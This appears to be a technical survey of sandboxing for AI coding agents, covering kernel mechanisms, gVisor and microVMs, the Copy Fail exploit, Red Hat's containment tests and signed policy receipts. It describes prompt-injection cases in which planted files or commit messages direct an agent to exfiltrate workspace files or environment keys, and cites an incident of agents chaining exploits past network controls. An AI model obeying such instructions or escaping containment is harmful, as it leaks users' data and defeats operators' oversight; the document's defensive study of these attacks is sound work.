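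An attacker may also use an allowed host in ways the operator did not intend. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that an outside researcher reported against Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Its proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other workspace files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the uploads because the host was on its list. Anthropic then added a second proxy that rejects any request without the session's own token.

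Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives access to every function available there. If the package mirror accepts uploads, a proxy that also checks the type of request could allow downloads and refuse uploads.

### Three designs

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sandlock combine these mechanisms differently. Sandlock uses Landlock or a seccomp filter to enforce every rule it can settle in advance, and sends a system call to its supervisor only when the decision depends on run-time information. It doesn't need namespaces, so the tests can run in the host's ordinary file tree while Landlock blocks access to most of it.

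Sandlock divides the enforcement of network rules between Landlock and its supervisor. If the policy names only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it alone. If the policy names hosts, the supervisor makes the connections. Sandlock looks up each host name once, at launch, and keeps the resulting addresses, so an attacker can't redirect an allowed name later. But these address checks can't distinguish between services that share an address. For rules about individual web requests, the supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy, whether or not the program reads the proxy variables. For encrypted requests, the program must again trust an extra certificate.

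Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime, which confines shell commands in its coding agent Claude Code, relies mainly on namespaces. On Linux it uses bubblewrap to build the file tree and a proxy on the host to decide which network destinations to allow. By default, a command can write only to the working directory and a temporary directory, but it can read most files on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user adds rules to prevent this. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because a process with open network access can send away any key it can read, and a process that can write anywhere can alter another program to get network access.

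Because sandbox-runtime uses mounts, it can make the exceptions that Landlock can't. It keeps shell startup files, version-control hooks and the agent's own settings read-only inside the writable working directory. If such a file doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder there while the command runs, so the command can't create the file. This blocks writes that the example policy allowed in /work.

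An optional seccomp filter can block local sockets, which code could otherwise use to reach services such as Docker's. The filter can refuse to create a local socket because the socket type is passed as a plain number, but it can't check which path a socket connects to because the path is stored in memory that the filter can't read. On Linux, a filter alone can therefore in practice only block all local sockets or allow them all, and blocking them breaks any test suite that uses one to connect to its own database.

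GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* also describes a bug in early versions of sandbox-runtime, which did not properly enforce the network limit when the policy listed no allowed domains. An operator who left the list empty to block all traffic could have allowed all of it instead. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

OpenShell is an open-source runtime for operators who run many agents. Its central gateway stores policies and delivers them to the sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, a supervisor runs inside every sandbox workload, where it launches the agent and acts as the local security boundary. The supervisor is therefore outside the agent's process. Red Hat, which is working with NVIDIA to bring OpenShell to its own products, notes that the supervisor and proxy share a kernel with the code they confine, so an attack on that kernel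 could corrupt the enforcement. Sandlock's supervisor and sandbox-runtime's proxy also depend on the kernel that runs the confined code.

OpenShell's proxy denies every outbound connection that the policy doesn't allow. It checks the destination, the port and the program making the connection, and can also check the type and path of a web request. So a policy can let the agent's own program reach a code-hosting service while refusing the same connection to other programs in the sandbox. This is less helpful for the test run, because if the package installer and the tests are both Python scripts, the Python interpreter makes the connection in both cases.

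The proxy also adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the sandbox never holds the credentials. Sandbox-runtime can do something similar on Linux by giving the command a placeholder and substituting the real value in requests to approved hosts. In both designs, the proxy must protect credentials as well as enforce rules.

An operator can change the network rules of NVIDIA's OpenShell while the agent runs, but must create a new sandbox to change its file or process rules. This is because OpenShell enforces network rules in a proxy that can load a new policy, whereas Landlock and seccomp do not let anyone loosen the restrictions on a running process. SHADI has the same division, and runtime updates to its network rules change only what its proxy allows.

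### How Sandlock performed

Wang and Zheng evaluated Sandlock on one laptop-class machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They compared it with programs running directly on the machine and with Docker in its usual configuration, where its service runs as root.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command, median of 20 runs | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
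| Redis database, write requests per second, median of 5 runs | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis, response time that 99% of requests beat | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Round trip of a 256-byte network message, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The startup result matters most for agents because they run so many short commands. The 5 ms Sandlock adds would be imperceptible, but Docker's delay of roughly a quarter of a second would add up. The last row shows the delay added by the supervisor, which handles each message the program sends when the policy names hosts. The extra 35 µs hardly matters when a request to a remote service takes 100 ms or more.

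The Redis figures are less useful for estimating how much Sandlock slows test runs. A database server that has already started makes few calls that involve the supervisor, but a test suite may open thousands of files. Sandlock has an option to hold back file changes until someone approves them, and when the operator turns on the default version of this option, every file opening goes through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng report that pytest and other common build tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but the paper gives no timings for these tools. It also reports that Sandlock can start about 1,900 confined copies of a process per second.

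They also ran ten checks of the restrictions, such as trying to read a file outside the allowed directories, connect to an unlisted host and exceed the memory limit. All ten gave the expected result. The checks used ordinary requests, so they show that the rules take effect but not how well the supervisor resists an attacker who tries to race or confuse it.

Besides kernel flaws, Wang and Zheng exclude side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. They say a small virtual machine remains the right choice where mutually hostile users share a host. The rented host in the running example is close to that case.

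### The example policy as kernel settings

Suppose the operator adds two rules to the example policy: the tests may not change the agent's settings file in /work, and they may use at most 4 GB of memory and 200 processes. A launcher could enforce this policy by combining namespaces with the filters above. The kernel would hold seven separate settings rather than a single object for the whole policy, and the proxy, an ordinary program outside the kernel, would make the remaining decision.

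| Written rule | Mechanism | What makes the decision | Can the operator loosen it during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only to /work | Mount namespace in which everything else is read-only | Kernel | Yes, with enough privilege on the host |
| Write only to /work (second barrier) | Landlock grant for writing beneath /work | Kernel | No |
| Leave the agent's settings file alone | Read-only mount over that file | Kernel | Yes, with enough privilege on the host |
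| Connect only to the mirror: no direct route | Network namespace with no outside connection | Kernel | Yes, by connecting an interface |
| Connect only to the mirror: no detour through local services | Seccomp filter that refuses new local sockets, with the proxy's relay left outside the filter | Kernel | No |
| Connect only to the mirror: the right host | Comparison of the requested host name with the allowed list | Proxy on the host | Yes, at any time |
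| Apply the limits to everything the tests start | Inherited restrictions, with no_new_privs to stop a program from gaining privileges | Kernel | No |
| Use at most 4 GB and 200 processes | Control group with memory.max and pids.max | Kernel | Yes, by writing new limits |

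## Shared kernels and separate kernels

Every limit in the example sandbox depends on the host's kernel, including those the proxy enforces, because the proxy runs on that kernel too. Putting the tests in a container doesn't change this, because a container is only a group of processes with its own namespaces, filters and limits. A host with fifty containers still has one kernel, and a single flaw in it can defeat all their restrictions.

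### How one kernel flaw crossed between containers

Researchers disclosed such a flaw, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), on April 29, 2026. It involves the page cache, the memory where the kernel keeps copies of files it has recently read. All processes on a host share these copies, even processes in different containers. According to Docker (2026), a process can use Copy Fail to change the cached copy of any file it can read, as long as it can create a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. The process needs no special privileges, and the exploit works on every unpatched kernel released since 2017.

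The tests can read the system libraries but can't write to them. A poisoned package could use Copy Fail to alter the cached copy of a library, and the next customer's job on the host would run the altered code. The read-only mounts and Landlock rules would still be in force, and the file on disk would be unchanged.

Once operators know about a flaw, they can sometimes filter out the requests that reach it. Docker's default seccomp filter had allowed the encryption sockets, so Docker changed it to refuse them. But programs can also create sockets with an older system call, socketcall, which passes the socket type in memory that the filter can't read. Docker blocked socketcall completely, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. In version 29.4.3, it removed the block and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, a similar part of the kernel. Both check the socket type when the kernel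 creates the socket. On a host that runs neither, the exploit can still use socketcall until the operator patches the kernel.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 20, 2026, and 11 across five programs that create sandboxes. The comparison exaggerates the difference in risk, because the kernel's total includes flaws that sandboxed code can't reach and fewer people examine the smaller programs. One of the five, libkrun, had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat it as unmeasured because its developers run no automated bug-finding. Still, the kernel's high total explains why engineers try to keep untrusted code away from it.

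### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the tests and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program, written in the language Go, that does a kernel's work. When a test opens /work/results.txt, the request goes through four steps:

1. The test process makes the usual system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry can't open host files itself, so it asks the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more access.
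4. The Gofer opens the file and returns a handle, which the Sentry uses to read and write on the test's behalf.

According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a system call through to the host. It implements each supported call itself, and its code is unlikely to contain the same bugs as the Linux version. For this reason, Andronchik and Lokhmakov judge that Copy Fail largely doesn't apply to gVisor, although they didn't run the exploit.

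The Sentry still makes some host calls, such as those for timers and for reading files that are already open. A seccomp filter limits it to this small set. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore needs a second flaw, in the host kernel code those calls reach. The limit is weaker when "directfs" lets the Sentry open files or host networking lets it create sockets. Anyone who relies on the limit has to know whether these options are on.

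The trusted computing base includes the Sentry, the Gofer and the host kernel code that handles their calls. gVisor also relies on the host's control groups to stop the tests from exhausting memory, on network rules set outside the sandbox, and on the host and processor to prevent attacks through hardware flaws. Compatibility is limited because the Sentry implements only commonly used functions. Wang and Zheng mention trouble with build tools that depend on details of system calls, and a test suite may well run such tools.

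### MicroVMs

A virtual machine uses processor features to run a complete guest operating system, whose own kernel handles system calls from the programs inside. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, supplies virtual disks and network cards. A microVM has a stripped-down kernel and few virtual devices, so it starts quickly. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is a monitor for microVMs. Kata Containers gives each pod, a small group of containers, its own lightweight virtual machine.

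Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared sandbox products on one server, using each product's default settings. The table gives their results for Daytona (which uses ordinary containers), gVisor, and E2B (which uses Firecracker). They ran a trivial command and a Python script that loads two data-analysis libraries, 100 times each, and recorded which system calls each sandbox made to the host.

| Measurement | Container (Daytona) | gVisor | Firecracker (E2B) |
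|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel version visible to the code | The host's | An artificial one | The guest's |
| Different host calls, trivial command | 57 | 33 | 13 |
| Different host calls, Python script | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| Host calls that the filter allows | No filter | 84 | 55 |
| Checks that revealed host details, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Published flaws in the sandbox software over two years | 4, all escapes | 3, no escapes | 2, both possible escapes |

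Daytona has no filter because it starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual filter, so its row doesn't describe containers in general. Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of host call for both workloads because the guest kernel handled most of their operations itself. This makes the traffic across the boundary easier to restrict.

With a microVM, the host's safety depends on the monitor and its virtual devices, the host kernel's virtualisation code, the processor, and any software that shares host directories with the guest. Two flaws in Firecracker, a microVM monitor, became public in 2026. One could let code in a guest write outside its permitted area of the monitor's memory, and the other could let an attacker overwrite host files by planting a misleading link. Nobody has published a complete host takeover through either flaw, but Firecracker had no published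 escape before them.

Products that use microVMs can differ as much in how well they isolate code as products of different kinds do. Microsandbox runs its monitor without a system-call filter, and Arrakis exposes more kernel code by letting ordinary programs in the guest use virtualisation features. gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware alone makes a system safer, because the host code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call.

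The guest's kernel also matters for rules that apply inside the guest. If a read-only mount in the guest protects the agent's settings file in /work, a flaw in the guest kernel could let the poisoned package overwrite that file without leaving the virtual machine. A proxy on the host would still enforce the network rule.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume an operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure it owns and trusts. They exclude attacks between customers and leaks through the processor's timing, both of which could matter on the rented host in the running example.

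### Start-up time and overhead

Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, measured how long gVisor takes to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with its software already loaded. They restored 50 snapshots five times each on a server with two 48-core processors. For a snapshot of *S* megabytes, the time in seconds was roughly

*T* = 0.32 + 0.0031 × *S*.

A 32 MB snapshot therefore takes about 0.42 seconds, of which a fixed 0.32 seconds is spent creating the sandbox. Sandlock ran a trivial command in about 6 ms, though on a different machine. Wang and Zheng consider containers and microVMs too much machinery for a 50 ms Python run, but such delays hardly matter in a twenty-minute test run.

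Loading packages can take much longer than creating the sandbox. When Sivaraman and colleagues started from an image that was not yet on the machine, the code was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15 of which were spent downloading and unpacking packages. They then planned 33 shared snapshots that together hold the packages most scripts need. Across 1,535 scripts, preparing a sandbox took an average of about 0.8 seconds with these snapshots, about 4.9 seconds with one large image that had the common packages installed, and 17 seconds when each sandbox installed its own. Every method ran inside gVisor, so these figures compare preparation methods and don't measure the time gVisor adds.

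*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate figures for runtime overhead from a deployment of healthcare agents on gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 ms longer, which hardly matters next to the 500 to 3,000 ms a model takes to respond. Reading files in sequence was 20% to 40% slower. That slowdown would affect a test suite that reads thousands of files more than it affected these agents, which spent most of their time waiting for the model.

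The evidence on microVM speed is weaker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't time the products they compared. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that starts a new Firecracker microVM for every job, and its designers chose Firecracker partly because it starts fast enough for that. Operators can hide the startup delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running.

### Red Hat's test of three configurations

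In July 2026, Red Hat tested a microVM and NVIDIA's OpenShell separately and together. It ran three copies of OpenCode, a coding agent, on one cluster, with the same container image and the same model, Gemma4-31b. The first copy ran in a Kata microVM with no filter on outbound traffic. The second ran in OpenShell inside an ordinary container, with a policy that allowed connections only to the model's server. The third ran in OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

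The first attack used a harmless-looking patch whose commit message contained instructions for the agent to read its environment variables, which can include API keys, and send them to another server. Red Hat assumed the model would obey and ran the sending command directly in each sandbox, so the test didn't measure how often the model would follow such instructions.

The second attack used Copy Fail to alter a text file in the container image. Red Hat then started a new ordinary container from the same image on the same machine and read the file there. Changed text would mean that the attack had crossed between containers through the shared page cache, which Red Hat cleared between tests.

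| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file that another container uses | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The microVM didn't stop the first attack because the command made an ordinary network connection, which left through the virtual network card. OpenShell's proxy refused the same connection because the policy didn't list the destination.

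Copy Fail succeeded under OpenShell even though Landlock, seccomp and no_new_privs were all active. It failed immediately in the microVM because the guest accesses its files through a sharing protocol that doesn't expose the host's page cache.

Red Hat sells the microVM product it tested, and it tried only one attack of each kind. Other defences could also have stopped these attacks. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends that agent sandboxes start with all network traffic denied, and such a rule on the cluster would have blocked the first attack without OpenShell. A seccomp filter on encryption sockets could have blocked the second. Red Hat argues that such a filter would break encryption software, but Docker shipped one, and the breakage it reported came from blocking socketcall. E2B, whose guest kernel leaves out the vulnerable module, claims that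 almost nothing legitimate uses these sockets. However, a separate kernel can confine an exploit of a flaw that nobody has found yet, while an operator can write such a filter only after learning where the flaw is. Copy Fail went unnoticed for about nine years.

### Protecting the host and protecting the data

Kernel separation protects the host and the other customers' jobs on it. It does little to protect the source code in /work, because the tests need that code inside the virtual machine. The poisoned package can steal the code without escaping the virtual machine if it can reach a server that will accept the upload. Outbound network rules address that theft, but they don't stop the package from attacking the kernel.

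The kernel that the network rules depend on also matters. In Red Hat's combined configuration, OpenShell's proxy ran on the guest kernel, so an attacker with a working exploit for that kernel could take over the proxy and send out the data even if the host remained safe. If the operator runs the proxy outside the virtual machine, the attacker must also find a flaw in the proxy or the monitor. Attackers sometimes find such flaws. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a chain of vulnerabilities to get past network controls, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

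### SideKernel and the use of sandboxes

SideKernel, which Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, runs the coding agent Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. Its monitor uses Apple's virtualisation software to boot a small Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project with an Ubuntu file tree, and each must match a fixed SHA-256 hash. The microVM can read and write the directory the user started it from. As with OpenShell, a proxy adds the agent's credentials to outgoing requests, although the credentials briefly enter the microVM at first login.

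Prasakis designed SideKernel for convenience, and some of its features widen access. For example, it automatically makes any port that opens in the guest available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there. A switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API, but users can't allow other destinations. SideKernel therefore can't enforce the example policy, which allows only the package mirror.

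Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests of features such as sharing files and keeping installed packages after a restart. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel passed three of the five network tests, and Docker Sandboxes passed all five. The tests don't measure security, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis acknowledges the bias in evaluating his own software, although he fixed the criteria for each test in advance.

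Before building SideKernel, its developer ran an informal online survey on sandbox use. He recruited the 80 respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and chat channels. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were running them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so.

A third of those 68 people worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the real share to be significantly lower. But the survey's wording may have led to an undercount. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox explained that the one built into their agent was sufficient, so they may have had some confinement. Counting them as users would raise the share to 49%. The most common reason for not using a sandbox was never having considered it, which 21 of the 35 reported. Among the 33 current and former users, the most frequent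 complaints were about networking and having to set up their tools again, with 8 mentions each. The survey covers people who run agents themselves, so it doesn't measure how often commercial operators confine their customers' jobs.

### What a separate kernel changes about the evidence

A customer who wants evidence about an ordinary container has to consider the host's kernel version, patches and settings, and any privileged software that could change them. All of these may differ between two hosts. A microVM starts from a kernel file and a file tree that the operator can reuse for every job, so a short list of reference values can cover thousands of runs. The customer could check once that a kernel build leaves out risky modules, as E2B's does, and then recognise that build by its hash.

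The list has to include everything the guest starts from. SideKernel lets users save installed packages and changed settings for later sessions, so the hash of the original file tree no longer covers all the software in use. Snapshots cause a similar problem. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some Python packages modify others when they load, so a script restored from a snapshot can behave differently because of a package it never requested. Evidence about that run needs to include hashes of both the snapshot and the kernel.

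A matching hash can also belong to outdated software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis had not updated its virtual machine monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, since February 2025, so its version predates the fix for a possible escape that became public in May 2026. Measuring the guest would not reveal this, because the monitor runs on the host, as does the proxy. The host can also read an ordinary microVM's memory and report the hash of a kernel it never started. Confidential virtual machines address that weakness with evidence that the processor signs.

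A policy digest contains even less information about the boundary. Red Hat's second and third configurations could load the same OpenShell policy file and produce the same hash, although Copy Fail altered another container's files in one and failed in the other. An operator could include the boundary in the hashed text. In Kubernetes, which manages such clusters, a single line in the sandbox's specification selects gVisor or Kata, as Podala Narasimha shows. Including that line in the hashed text would make the hash change with the choice, but the hash would identify only the boundary the operator requested, because the cluster's configuration determines which software the line starts.

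## How a sandbox policy is hashed and tied to an execution

The customer can recompute a policy digest only from exactly the same bytes, and a single extra space changes the whole hash. Suppose the operator writes the example policy by hand:

```
{ "write": ["/work"], "connect": ["mirror.example"], "max_processes": 200 }
```

The sandbox software then loads the policy and saves its own copy:

```
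{"connect":["mirror.example"],"max_processes":2e2,"write":["/work"]}
```

Two copies of the same policy can have different hashes if they are written differently in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The spaces between items and the order of named entries don't affect the meaning in JSON, and 200 can also be written as 2e2. These differences change the bytes, and therefore the hash. A customer who compared the hashes would wrongly suspect that the operator had changed the policy.

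### Canonical JSON

Canonicalization removes these differences by converting the data to one agreed form before anyone hashes it. The parties can still store and send the policy in any layout. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, describe the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Farley's receipts use. It has four main rules:

1. Leave out all whitespace between items.
2. Sort the named entries of every object by name, including objects inside other objects.
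3. Write text, numbers and the words true, false and null exactly as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.
4. Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes.

Under these rules, both copies of the example policy become the same line:

```
{"connect":["mirror.example"],"max_processes":200,"write":["/work"]}
```

JCS (Rundgren et al.) doesn't allow duplicate names because they make the input ambiguous. If a policy had two entries called "write", the customer's software might use one and the sandbox the other.

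JCS treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, a format that can't represent every whole number above 2^53, about 9 quadrillion. Two different numbers above that point can therefore have the same canonical form and the same hash. No realistic memory limit is that large, but a system-call filter may compare a 64-bit argument with such a number. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing these numbers as text.

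JCS always turns equal data into equal bytes, but two policies can have the same effect without being equal data. JCS keeps lists in their original order because the order may matter. A policy that allows reading /usr and /lib therefore has a different hash from one that allows /lib and /usr, although a sandbox would treat them alike. The paths /work and /work/ also give different hashes. These mismatches can cause a check to reject an acceptable policy, but not to accept a wrong one. Sandbox software can prevent many of them by sorting its lists of paths and writing each path in a standard form before hashing.

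Another approach is to hash the original bytes and require everyone to keep them. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a competing draft, links each record to the previous one by hashing the earlier record exactly as sent. If a database reformats the JSON, the link breaks. JCS tolerates reformatting, but the signer and the verifier must both canonicalize the JSON correctly.

### How Farley's draft computes the policy digest

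Version 03 of the receipts draft, which Farley dated August 29, 2026 and submitted as an individual, contains a complete method for computing the policy digest. In version 02, two months earlier, Farley had defined the digest only as a hash of the policy document in effect. The new method works as follows:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each policy file separately.
2. List the file names with their hashes, sorted by name.
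3. Put the list in a manifest *M*, together with the name of the policy engine (the software that evaluates the policy) and a label for the method.
4. Canonicalize *M* and hash the result.

As a formula, with ‖ for joining text and hex for writing bytes as hexadecimal digits:

policy_digest = "sha256:" ‖ hex(SHA-256(JCS(*M*)))

If the policy is structured configuration, as in the example, the software canonicalizes it before step 1 and treats it as a file called policy.json. The canonical manifest for the example policy is then the following line, where *h* stands for the 64 hexadecimal digits of the policy's own hash:

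```
{"construction":"acta-policy-digest-v1","engine":"builtin","files":[{"name":"policy.json","sha256":"h"}]}
```

When a policy is written in a dedicated policy language, the software hashes the exact bytes of each source file, so even adding a comment changes the digest.

The method hashes each file separately because joining the files first would lose the boundaries between them. In Farley's example, one policy has two files containing "ab" and "c", and another has two files containing "a" and "bc". Joining the files would produce "abc" for both policies, so they would have the same hash.

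The ambiguity could matter for a sandbox. Suppose a launcher reads one writable directory from each policy file, and the files contain no line breaks. Two files containing "/work" and "/cache" make both directories writable, while a single file containing "/work/cache" makes only that subdirectory writable. The joined text is the same in both cases, so an operator could show the customer the narrow policy and run the wide one. A separator between the files wouldn't solve this, because a file could contain the separator. In Farley's manifest, the two policies have different numbers of entries, so their digests differ.

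JCS sorts property names by UTF-16 code unit, while Farley sorts file names by Unicode code point. The two orders can differ if a name contains an emoji or another character from the higher Unicode ranges. JCS doesn't reorder the file list, so software that sorts it by the wrong rule computes a different digest. Operators can avoid this by using plain ASCII file names.

The customer also needs the policy files. Farley describes a bundle that contains the files with their names and hashes, which the operator can publish at a web address that includes the digest or send directly. The customer hashes each file, rebuilds the manifest and compares the result with the digest in the receipt. Without the files and a published method, the customer has to trust the operator about which policy the digest refers to.

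Some older receipts have this problem. Before version 0.10.0, protect-mcp, the draft's reference software, computed digests by methods specific to each policy engine and kept only 16 hexadecimal digits, or 64 bits. Finding two inputs that share a 64-bit hash takes about 2^32 (4 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. An operator who writes both a strict and a permissive policy could vary harmless details in each until their shortened hashes matched. Farley advises verifiers to treat these older values as labels.

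### The receipt and its signature

Farley designed the receipts mainly for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. A gateway between the agent and the tool evaluates each request against the policy and signs a receipt for the decision. Suppose the agent asks to run the test suite through a tool called run_tests. The receipt might look like this, with the long values shortened:

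```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "run_tests",
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:...",
    "issued_at": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:...",
    "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:..."
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:...",
    "sig": "..."
  }
}
```

The decision can also be "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval". If it is "require_approval", the gateway holds the request until a person approves it. The policy digest is optional, so a valid receipt might not identify any policy.

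The gateway signs the receipt by canonicalizing the payload and applying Ed25519, a widely used method that produces a 64-byte signature. The signature covers the whole payload, so changing the decision or the digest afterwards makes verification fail. The signature doesn't cover the algorithm name or the key identifier beside it, but changing either also makes verification fail.

The customer must get the operator's public key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could sign a new payload with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would verify. Farley added this rule in version 02, after a public test of version 01 exposed the weakness.

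Developers can easily disagree about which bytes to sign. Version 01 had contradictory instructions, to sign the canonical payload in one part and to sign its hash in another. Farley credits Michael Msebenzi, who built an independent verifier, with finding further contradictions in version 02. Version 03 also has to support an older receipt layout without a separate payload, where the signature covers everything in the receipt except itself. A verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject a genuine receipt. ScopeBlind, Farley's company, claims that more than 14 implementations now produce identical canonical bytes.

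Each receipt can contain a hash of the one before it, which links the receipts into a chain. The gateway computes this hash over the entire previous receipt, including its signature:

previousReceiptHash = "sha256:" ‖ hex(SHA-256(JCS(previous receipt)))

Every receipt except the first, which omits the field, stores a hash of the previous receipt. If someone removes or alters a receipt in the middle of the chain, the hash stored in the next receipt no longer matches. The hash covers the signature so that signing the same payload again, perhaps with a new key, also changes the hash.

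### What the receipt contains about the sandbox

The policy digest in a receipt is a hash of the policy the gateway used for its access decision. That policy might let an agent use run_tests but not delete_database, and it needn't contain any mounts, Landlock rules or system-call filters. If the operator keeps the sandbox settings in another file, all of those settings can change without affecting the digest.

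Farley defines an optional field, sandbox_state, that records whether the execution environment had operating-system containment active at the time of the decision. Its value can be "enabled", "disabled" or "unavailable", none of which identifies the mechanism or its rules. The value could be "enabled" both for a launcher that hides one directory and for one that enforces the full example policy.

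agentsh's *Secure Sandbox* documentation describes a case where the single word would hide an important difference. This tool adds restrictions to sandboxes from several providers. One provider, Freestyle, uses a kernel built without Landlock, so the tool's default settings for it permit a weaker mode. In that mode the tool still uses seccomp, a network proxy, control groups and its own protected workspace. "Enabled" would be a fair description with or without Landlock.

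The draft is also inconsistent about when the value applies. Its definition refers to the time of the decision, but it later assigns the field to a separate receipt that the operator issues after the tool has run. Its example receipt for a newly started subagent also contains the field. None of the draft's six receipt types is specifically for a completed tool call, although developers can add their own. The customer would need to ask the operator whether "enabled" describes the moment before the tests started or the run itself.

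### Tying a receipt to a command

Another optional field, payload_digest, can hold a hash of the tool's input or output. If the input is the full test command, the hash ties the receipt to that command. Farley also defines action_ref, a hash used to show that two policy engines evaluated the same action. It covers the agent, the type of action, the permissions required and the time, but not the text of the command.

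*CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* (2026), a rival draft, emphasizes this link more. Its signature covers an identifier for the tool call, a hash of the arguments and the version of the rules, and the receipt is also tied to a canonical form of the verifier's configuration. A customer could therefore tell whether a receipt for "run the unit tests" had been reused for a different command. The verifier is still the software that checked the request, so its configuration need not include the kernel settings.

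Linking a policy to an approved command also doesn't prove what ran. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype built on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The prototype proves that an agent's plan satisfies a policy and ties the proof to a hash of the plan, so nobody can reuse the proof for another plan. A gateway separately rejects nonces it has already received. Tying the proof to the execution itself was outside the prototype's scope. For example, a proof for the plan "run pytest in /work" would still be valid if the operator ran pytest outside the sandbox.

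### sb-runtime as an example

ScopeBlind's sb-runtime originally combined a policy engine, a Linux sandbox and signed receipts in one program. According to another copy of its README, *sb runtime*, the policy component evaluates rules in Cedar, an access-policy language from Amazon Web Services. The sandbox component applies Landlock and seccomp, and the receipt component signs and links the records. A user gives sb-runtime a policy file, a directory for receipts and a command to run.

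If a program of this kind signs the receipt before the kernel has accepted or refused the restrictions, the receipt can record which restrictions the program intended to apply, but not whether the program succeeded in applying them.

ScopeBlind's *sb-runtime* README now limits the project to Cedar decisions and receipts, and recommends nono, an independent open-source tool, for the sandbox. It describes sb-runtime's own Landlock and seccomp code as legacy, to be removed in a future release. ScopeBlind's organisation page still describes sb-runtime as kernel-level enforcement. Separating the sandbox from the receipts lets the operator choose a better-maintained sandbox, but the program that signs the receipt no longer sets the kernel rules.

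The receipts can name the sandbox in a field called sandbox_backend. *sb-runtime Governed Example* stresses that the signature covers this field, so an operator can't produce a receipt under "none" and later present it as the product of a hardened sandbox. But the signature protects the field only after signing, so an operator who controls the key can still sign a false name.

Even a receipt that names the sandbox truthfully can omit details that affect security. A receipt that named only OpenShell would look the same for both of Red Hat's OpenShell setups, although only the one in a microVM stopped Copy Fail. The example's main advertised benefit is that one Cedar policy gives equivalent receipts whatever sandbox surrounds the agent. An auditor of access decisions can therefore check every receipt in the same way, but can't tell from the policy digest whether the sandbox was strong, weak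 or absent.

### What a containment digest would have to cover

A hash meant as evidence of containment must cover the settings that determine what the tests could do. Many policy files leave some of those settings to the sandbox software. In *kavach 0.25.3*, a sandbox library, the policy structure lists the Landlock rules but gives the seccomp profile only by name, such as "basic" or "strict". If a later release changed which system calls "strict" allows, the policy would keep the same hash.

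Covering one kernel mechanism isn't enough either. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a sandbox for training agents and gives its policy as four conditions on a process *P* and all its descendants:

- writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*
- reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*
- net(*P*) = ∅
- wall(*P*) ≤ *T*

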